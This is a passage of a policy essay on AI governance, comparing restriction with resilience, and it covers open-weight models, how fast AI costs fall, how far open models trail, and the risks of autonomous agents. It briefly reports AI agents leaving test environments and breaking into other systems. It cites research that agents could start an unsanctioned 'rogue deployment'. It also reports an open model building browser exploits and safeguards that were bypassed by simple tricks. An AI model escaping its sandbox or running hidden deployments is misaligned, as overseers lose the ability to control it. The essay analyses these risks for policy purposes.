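The 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities require governments to adopt extraordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a rule more extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A rule can be extraordinary without doing all three, but the more of them it does, the stronger its justification must be.

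They consider voluntary tests before a model's release fairly ordinary, and export controls on chips modest. They see a ban on open-weight models as much more drastic, because it would burden developers and every honest user to stop a few criminals. *AI as Normal Technology* also objects on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

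Precaution is easier to defend when the first demonstration of harm might be a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it is sometimes justified, and that societies gave governments new powers when terrorists began using dynamite. They mainly object that restricting AI would have serious downsides and still fail. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but they argue that the need for enriched uranium made it at least partly enforceable. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are public and a government or rich company can easily pay for even a leading model.

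This argument gives too little weight to chips, which do limit who can build a frontier model, but it is more convincing when applied to what Toner calls a fixed-capability target. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government trying to keep such a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even rented access. They ask advocates of restriction to say how far they would go.

Hendrycks and colleagues do set a limit for open weights: models with the skills of an expert virologist should not be released. But even if that limit stayed the same, it would apply to more people each year as training gets cheaper, as in Toner's uranium example.

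Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that restriction would fail suddenly. If a government relied on it and neglected other defences, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could give the capability to many people at once, with little to stop them. If restriction left only a few models on the market, one flaw could expose everybody who used them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

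### Resilience, and why governments neglect it

The alternative is *resilience*, which Kapoor and Narayanan, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They distinguish a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, from the harm that may follow. A resilient society makes shocks less likely to cause harm and limits the harm they do cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort policies for resilience into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge, for instance by funding research and hiring technical experts into government. The third provides specific safeguards, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They think these three would help however AI develops. The fourth spreads power through open models, competition and multiple regulators, which they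 admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend this fourth group cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why restriction tempts American governments, which have found it increasingly hard to get ordinary policy done. But the need for joint action is also a serious problem for their own proposal. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which favours resilience, notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. We should compare restriction and resilience as real governments would carry them out, taking into account that they may not fund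 the defences resilience depends on.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses. That is a good reason to start improving it, but the improvements may come too late to help a hospital that criminals attack next year.

### Power in few hands

Restricting a capability leaves it with the few who already have it. Bostrom's own scheme includes dangers that come from a small number of powerful actors, and defenders of open models worry about lesser abuses too. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The market is already concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers'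 share of US businesses' working use of AI through APIs at about 88%. (The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models.)

Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. The company behind a closed model can read her questions, and her government may demand them or send a spy to steal them. She may not have a bank card that the company accepts. A model running on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of prominent activists to use AI.

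Two events in June 2026 gave some support to these worries. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 that sometimes passed a user's request to a weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, unless it suspected them of distillation. After researchers protested, it apologised and made those switches visible too. The next day the White House imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos altogether. The Stimson Center notes that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the controls were a safety measure or a punishment.

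Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both open and closed models, organised a public letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's safety warnings seriously but argues that they should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

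Open weights only partly address concentrated power. They spread models without spreading chips, so a large company can run millions of copies while a dissident runs one. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need. The government that the dissident opposes can download the same model. A state can divide control of a dangerous technology among many officials, as nuclear powers do with their weapons, so that no one person can easily misuse it, but this does little to protect someone threatened by the whole government.

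### Where refused customers go

Restriction may also strengthen American developers' competitors. Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that legitimate foreign customers barred from American AI will turn to those competitors, whose models would improve with the new users' data and feedback. Customers who left might not return. Jamison writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and openly wants the rest of the world to depend on American technology. Jamison accepts restrictions on hostile governments and on capabilities with clear military uses.

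Potential customers had similar concerns. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an Indian commentary from April 2026, warned that India could lose access to any AI defences it rented from the United States because of American foreign policy, and recommended open models instead. Two months later, the White House's order against Anthropic showed that this could happen. The Stimson Center expects that some countries may choose Chinese models for this reason.

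Jamison is mainly concerned about the loss of American profit and influence, and a customer's move from one careful company to another doesn't make anybody less safe. The risk rises if the new supplier is less careful, or if the customer downloads a model that nobody can monitor. It is unclear whether many customers have done this, and Anthropic's withdrawal lasted only a few weeks.

Even if the argument is right, it supports selling monitored accounts to more people, which is very different from publishing a model's weights. Stout defends both but wants the main controls to apply to rented access, because the company running a model can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can.

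### How governments lost control of cryptography

Defenders of open models often compare AI to cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, which governments once dominated partly because the machines were so expensive. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its Bombes, which broke German codes. Computing then became much cheaper. A scientific calculator that sold for under $100 in the late 1970s would have cost around a million dollars in 1945. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) observed that cheap digital hardware had made high-grade encryption affordable for cash machines and computer terminals.

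According to Communications of the ACM, colleagues had warned the two against working in a field that the US government dominated. Van Oorschot explains in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that very little technical writing on the field was public before their papers.

Cheap machines alone would not have given the public secure communication, because two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and somebody had to carry it to them. If every pair in a group of *n* people needs its own key, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or about 500,000 for a thousand people and 500 billion for a million. Unlike an army, the general public has no couriers or fixed chain of command.

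Diffie and Hellman proposed that each person have a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key to unlock it. A million people would then need only a million pairs of keys and no couriers. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman found a practical way to do this, now called RSA, and *Scientific American* described it that August. So a published idea removed an organisational obstacle, the kind Horowitz thinks can matter as much as money. Price still mattered, because most people did not own a computer that could run RSA properly until the early 1990s.

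The US government helped to end its own control over encryption. In 1973 it asked for proposals for a standard way to encrypt computer data, and in 1976 it approved one, which made wide public use possible for the first time. But it still treated encryption software as a munition. It expected Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence, so he sued on free-speech grounds. The government also opened a criminal investigation of another programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually relaxed the rules.

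Officials warned that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, and criminals did. Most people still think wide access to encryption turned out well, because online banking and shopping depend on it.

Encryption turned out well largely because cheaper computing helps the defender more than the attacker. An attacker can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number to try. The 1976 standard used 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion keys. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second could try them all in 20 hours. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about ten billion billion years, while the user would need hardly any more computing than before. Ten extra bits offset a thousandfold fall in the price of computing, provided nobody finds a shortcut.

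### Which AI capabilities resemble encryption

An AI capability resembles encryption if defenders can stay ahead of attackers at little expense as it spreads. Filtering phishing and helping programmers write secure code probably meet this condition. Some tools for these tasks need very capable models, so restricting the models would also restrict the defence.

Finding flaws in software is a harder case, because the same discovery can help attackers or defenders, depending on who makes it. Kapoor and Narayanan originally expected automated tools to favour defenders. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance, and admit they underestimated how fast AI could improve at cybersecurity. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*,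 also finds an open model with Mythos's abilities harder to defend than earlier open models.

Defenders may also be slow to use what they get. Project Glasswing left a backlog of repairs, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds the same problem with other new models. A hospital may have to test every update before installing it, while an attacker can adopt a new tool without a committee's approval. Wide access doesn't solve this. Kapoor and Narayanan propose funding expert help for schools, hospitals and power companies, and rewards for people who report flaws. They add that restriction gives such organisations only a few months before attackers have similar models. This is a fairly strong answer for software, as long as someone uses those months to make repairs.

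Designing pathogens is unlike breaking encryption, because defenders can lengthen an encryption key but can't strengthen immune systems in a similar way. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online, and that controls on materials and equipment work against any attacker. But an AI model can analyze a failed experiment and suggest what to try next, unlike a web page. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI now consider a major AI-enabled biological attack a credible concern.

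Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good idea whether or not governments restrict models, so it does not show that open access is safer. Screening lowers an attack's chance of success under both policies, which leaves *d* in the inequality above unchanged. Only defences that wide access makes possible can lower *d*. Such defences are easy to name in software, where millions of people can check and protect their own systems, but much harder to name in biology, because few people could use a virology assistant to develop a vaccine.

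The last reply to advocates of openness is that nobody can recall published weights. Nobody could recall RSA either, but that mattered little because RSA mainly helped defenders. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai can no longer remove that risk by withdrawing the model. This also limits Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to be ready to change course, since a government that does so can block only future releases.

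Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that withholding one model achieves little if somebody else will soon publish an equivalent. That is a good answer when several developers are about to reach the same capability, but it is weak when one developer is well ahead. Even the Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. A developer who waits can still publish later, and can meanwhile widen selective access like Project Glasswing's as defenders repair their systems. For software, a few months' wait may be enough to find out whether defenders can cope, but for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, it is hard to say what evidence would show that publication is safe.

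## How fast the cost is falling, and for whom

A developer that withholds a dangerous model gains time only until someone else can match it, and falling costs help determine when that happens. The costs of training and running a model at a fixed level of capability are both falling, at different rates, while the cost of frontier models is rising. Anyone who confuses these three costs can report that the cost of AI fell 60-fold or rose 3.5-fold in the same year.

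### Training a model to catch up

For some time the standard estimate came from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent rate far higher. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The analysis covers developers who are catching up with others, not how fast the leaders' own methods improve. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is attainable. They may also know roughly how the leader got there, and they can use existing models to produce training data.

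MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. It divided the scores into levels five points apart. For each level, it took the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it, then fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required to reach that level. The median across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. MIRI's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

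Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, did better on the tests and took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-eleventh as many.

Part of the gap between 3-fold and 16-fold comes from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems step by step. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate. Post-training has improved greatly since 2023, and MIRI believes it used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in its data, so it adds a lot of ability with little extra compute.

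Distillation also raises the figure, because the compute recorded for a student model excludes the compute used for its teacher. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from the main analysis in a later paper for this reason. MIRI keeps them in, since followers will use other people's models unless someone stops them. That seems right for estimating what followers can do today, but the 16-fold rate then applies only to developers who have a teacher model. Others would progress more slowly.

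### How far to trust the estimate

The results for single levels range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, a spread that casts doubt on them. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025, got results from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10, and judged the method unreliable. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so one underestimate can set the trend for a whole level. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold because of a few database errors.

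The first model to reach a score can also distort the trend if it used far more compute than necessary. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to score 45 points, and it used a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. A week is too short for training to have become many times more efficient. One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Without those two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point.

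The complaint that benchmarks overstate newer models' abilities is harder to answer. Developers tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was the first model in the data to score 25 points. A year later, one of the models that set the trend at that level was EXAONE 4.0, which has 1.2 billion parameters and is small enough for a phone. The critic had no explanation for this result. Small models may really have improved that much, or this one may be much better at tests than at other tasks.

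Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold over the following year, compared with the 20-fold fall implied by MIRI's analysis.

Better chips add to the savings from better methods. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. The table multiplies the annual rate by three estimates of the gain from methods and shows what it would cost to repeat a training run that used $100 million of compute.

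| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $22 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| 16-fold | $4.2 million | $180,000 | $7,400 |
| 60-fold | $1.1 million | $13,000 | $140 |

The 60-fold rate can't last three years at any one level, because nobody is going to train a $100 million model for $140. Most levels in MIRI's data cover a much shorter time. Only three have more than two years of records, and at those the compute needed fell 9-, 11- and 16-fold a year. All three start from the same model, GPT-4, so they are not really independent, but I think roughly tenfold a year is a more believable rate over several years. That is still about three times the older estimate.

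### Running a model

Roodman and Bye measured their 13-fold yearly fall in running costs by finding the lowest cost, at each date, of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model got the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

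The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, most of the fall in price will come soon after they appear, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

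Gundlach and colleagues, whose lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year covers April 2024 to November 2025, also estimated how much of the fall in prices comes from better methods. Prices also fall because chips improve and because competing companies accept smaller profits. To limit the effect of profits, they looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so their price should stay close to the cost of the chips. After dividing out the improvement in chips, they estimated that better methods alone account for about threefold a year.

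A price war between AI companies does not help a group that runs a stolen model on its own machines. Such a group gains only from better methods and better chips, which together give about a 4.5-fold improvement a year if we combine the threefold estimate with Epoch AI's figure for chips. The group gains that much only if it keeps switching to newer, more efficient models, and much less if it keeps using the one it stole.

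*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the measured fall in prices depends heavily on the method. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of any one model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, prices roughly halved each year, still far short of a 13-fold fall. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and customers pay for every word. The quality-adjusted rate of 0.73 log points a year is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and changes by 0.49 when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked are left out.

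These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can do a job, while Zhu measures the whole market, where many customers pay for more than they need. Roodman and Bye's measure is probably closer to what an attacker who shops around would pay.

A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Qwen3-30B-A3B saved compute in training, but it used about seven times as many words as the older model to complete the same tests. At typical prices, running the tests cost about $38 on the new model and $3.40 on the old one.

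For some attacks, though, the running cost is already too low to be much of a barrier. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into six recent releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. Finding an unknown flaw would be harder, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look. For a criminal who can already afford $1,000, a drop to $100 would mainly allow ten times as many attacks for the same money.

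### The frontier

The compute used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so this agrees well with the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of the 2026 spending pays for answering customers' questions, so it isn't the cost of developing a model, but it does show roughly how large the companies competing at the frontier now are. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build.

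Most states could not quickly match the largest AI data centres even if they had the money. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese-made chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

The best models are also getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are bigger and reason at greater length. About half of the measured progress on the PhD-level science exam came with higher spending per answer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score on a set of puzzles. So a dangerous ability may at first be too expensive for anyone but a government or large company to use, even if the developer sells access to everyone. That protection would not last long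 if prices then fell as fast as Roodman and Bye find.

### How far open-weight models trail

The people who gain most from falling costs may be those who never train a model. For them, the important figure is the wait until a developer publishes the weights of a model as good as today's best.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes a similar comparison using its own index of ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's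 AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
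| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates are too short. Developers can prepare a model for public benchmark questions, and followers seem to do this more than leaders. Private benchmarks may be a better guide to abilities that nobody trains for openly, such as planning an attack.

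All these lags also start when a closed model appears publicly. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private before then, which would give the leaders more warning than the table implies.

It is not clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap in that field had narrowed by the middle of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the general gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. Raschka's figures for major releases since 2024 range from about two to six months, with no obvious trend. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, is now 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind.

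The case of Claude Mythos Preview fits the shorter estimates. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment also supports their claim. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

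In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because closed models are also quickly getting cheaper. The prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) support this. Renting Kimi, an open model, from Moonshot costs the same per word as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so price gives honest customers little reason to prefer the open model. But an attacker wants a model that nobody monitors, which a cheaper closed model doesn't offer.

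### What a cheap training run leaves out

When a developer announces that it trained a good model for a few million dollars, the figure usually covers the compute for the final training run. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $4 million at Epoch AI's estimates of compute per dollar.

A newcomer who wanted to repeat the work would also have to pay for researchers, data, and the experiments that fail before the final run succeeds. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open-weight models and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a newcomer would have to work out much of it alone.

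Staff and data costs do not fall as fast as compute costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $4 million on a final run, $6 million on experiments, $12 million on staff and $3 million on data, for a total of $25 million. If the compute bill for the final run and experiments then falls 20-fold, from $10 million to $500,000, while staff and data costs stay the same, the total falls only 38%, to $15.5 million. Later developers may need fewer experiments than the first, and AI systems that speed up research could reduce the staff bill too, but a group without capable researchers will not make much progress, even with cheap compute.

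The largest omission is the work of other developers. A company that distils a closed model benefits from a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the model's owner detects this and cuts off access, the company loses that advantage, at least for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Anthropic reportedly once cut off OpenAI's staff from Claude. Some of the fall in training costs therefore depends on how well leading developers guard their models. Policy can change that, but it can't reverse improvements in methods that everybody already knows.

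Fine-tuning relies even more on other people's work, because it starts with a finished model. A group with about $10,000, the sum reported for one DeepSeek model, can train a model further on a speciality such as virology. The group is much less likely to give the model general abilities that the original developer could not give it with a thousand times the budget.

### Who can build, adapt and run

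Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build a frontier model. Many more groups can build a model as good as the frontier models of a year or two ago, since the whole project might cost tens of millions of dollars, with the final training run only a small part of that. These groups include well-funded startups, most governments of rich countries and perhaps some universities that pool their money. Almost anybody can run an open-weight model, and criminal and terrorist groups with a few skilled members can adapt one.

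The best models are still not easy to run. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even a compressed copy fills hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. But a user can rent suitable chips by the hour, or wait up to a year for an equally good model that fits on a consumer graphics chip.

A small group can match a new frontier model sooner by downloading an equivalent than by training one, even on the most extreme estimate of how fast training is getting cheaper. Suppose the new model takes $500 million of compute to train and the group can spend $1 million. Allowing for better chips as well, the group would have to wait a little over four years to train an equivalent at the older threefold rate, about two years at the 16-fold rate, and nearly 17 months at the 60-fold rate. These figures leave out the cost of staff and data, so the real waits would be longer. If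 the pattern of recent years continues, someone will publish the weights of an equally good model within three to ten months.

How long a group must wait until it can afford to train a model would start to matter if governments stopped both the publication and the theft of model weights. For now, which general-purpose models a group with $1 million can use next year depends more on whether a few companies publish their weights than on the price of compute. If Moonshot and Z.ai both stopped releasing weights, anyone could still download Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind their models.

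## What changes when the system can act by itself

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to attack a hospital still has to choose the target, tell the model what to do and notice when it goes wrong. AI agents already do some of this work, since they can plan a task, carry it out on a computer and try another way when they fail. The more of this work they do, the less the danger depends on their owner's intentions and skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to check whether a proposal treats the actor as a person, a person working with AI, or an AI system. Policies that try to keep dangerous models away from terrorists treat the actor as a person.

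### Disaster without a malicious builder

The Federation of American Scientists uses a familiar national security formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. "Threat" covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their abilities. If nobody wants to use a weapon, the threat is zero and so is the risk, however poor the defences. Highly autonomous systems make the first two terms harder to separate, because weak oversight, a vulnerability, could let an AI system itself become a threat.

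Very few people want to commit mass murder, but everybody makes mistakes. Deterrence also does less good, because a threat of retaliation works on people who are deciding whether to do harm, and a developer who sincerely believes its system is safe isn't deciding that. Liability still gives the developer a reason to test more carefully, although no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. (This is the kind of danger that Toner leaves out of her case for adaptation.)

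Suppose that each of *n* builders makes one system, and that each system independently has a chance *q* of an error that leads to disaster. As in Sotos's model, the separate chances of avoiding disaster multiply, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Builders | Chance of disaster for each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
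| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |

When the number of builders rises tenfold, each has to become about ten times safer to keep the total risk the same. Builders also rarely stop at one system. If ten builders make three systems each, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 79%.

In Sotos's model, a price cut did little harm if the only new users it added were hospitals and drug companies. But when the system can act by itself, a hospital adds as much risk as any other user running the same system with the same faults.

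Nobody has measured *q*, and it must depend heavily on what the system can do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems, and the research group METR investigated one such incident. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That would be far less serious than a catastrophe. But these were leading companies with large safety teams, and a newcomer on a small budget would probably be worse at noticing a rogue deployment.

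### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that one builder's error is independent of another's. This is unlikely, because nearly all developers train language models in similar ways, and many followers start from the same open-weight model or distil the same closed one. A fault in the method or the original model could appear in all of their systems.

Ten builders could each have a 5% chance of disaster in several ways. At one extreme, their errors are independent. At the other, they all use one method that has a 5% chance of being fatally flawed, so either all of them fail or none does. In an intermediate case, the shared method has a 4% chance of being flawed, and if it is sound, each builder still has about a 1% chance of making a separate error.

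| Source of errors | At least one disaster | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Mostly shared | 14% | 4% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of disasters is 0.5 in every row. Sharing makes the disasters happen together, so there is a good chance of none and a small chance of ten. If a single disaster would end civilisation, sharing is an improvement, and an eleventh builder who copies the other ten adds no risk. But sharing may be much worse if people could recover from one disaster, because ten failures at once leave no unaffected system to help with repairs.

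The risk therefore depends on how costs fall as well as how fast. If training from scratch becomes cheap, each new builder can fail in a new way, whereas builders who cheaply copy an existing system will mostly repeat its faults. Copies still differ in practice, because their owners give them different tools and tasks and some will remove safeguards. Shared methods also mean that if the first failure is small and the developer reports it honestly, the other nine can correct the same fault before it hurts anyone, but only if they build their systems later or can still change them.

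### The least cautious builder decides

These calculations assume that every builder goes ahead, but a builder can also wait. Developers looking at the same design might disagree about whether it is safe to run. If each can run it without the others' permission, the most optimistic developer decides whether it runs.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that letting any one of several agents act alone causes trouble even when they all want the common good. In their model, *N* agents can each take a step whose true value to the world is *V*. Each agent estimates *V* with an independent random error, as likely to be positive as negative, and acts if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, each agent has some chance *p* of wrongly estimating it as positive, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1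 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the step is harmful by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. A lone agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. If the ten agents acted on the average of their estimates, instead of each acting on its own, they would wrongly go ahead less than once in a thousand times.

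Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with rabbits. Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have brought some over. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

One remedy is for each agent to demand stronger evidence as the number of others rises. In a version of the model where the true value is uncertain, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four agents only if it exceeds one standard deviation. But an agent then needs some idea of how many others could act. This was easy to know when three or four companies could train a leading model. As costs fall, a developer can't count the others, and the newest developers are the least likely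 to have heard of the problem.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that agents can avoid the curse by allowing for it in their decisions. This is right, but a policy on dangerous systems has to account for agents who don't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. The original model gives this view some support. If a step is beneficial by one standard deviation, a lone agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while four agents all hold back less than 0.1% of the time. With many independent builders, somebody will almost certainly try a good idea.

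That argument is strong where people can undo a bad idea, which is why few of us want a committee to approve every new app. But the builders disagree about whether an owner can still switch off a system that acts by itself.

The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when any member of a group can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A treaty that let each of twenty governments veto a new AI system would block too many good systems, for the same reason that twenty builders free to act alone would run too many bad ones.

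### Racing

Companies and governments have motives besides the common good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

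If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals, because a team that skips a precaution improves its chance of winning but faces the extra danger only if it wins, and with many rivals it would probably have lost anyway.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. It takes every precaution if its lead is comfortable, but hardly any if a rival is just behind.

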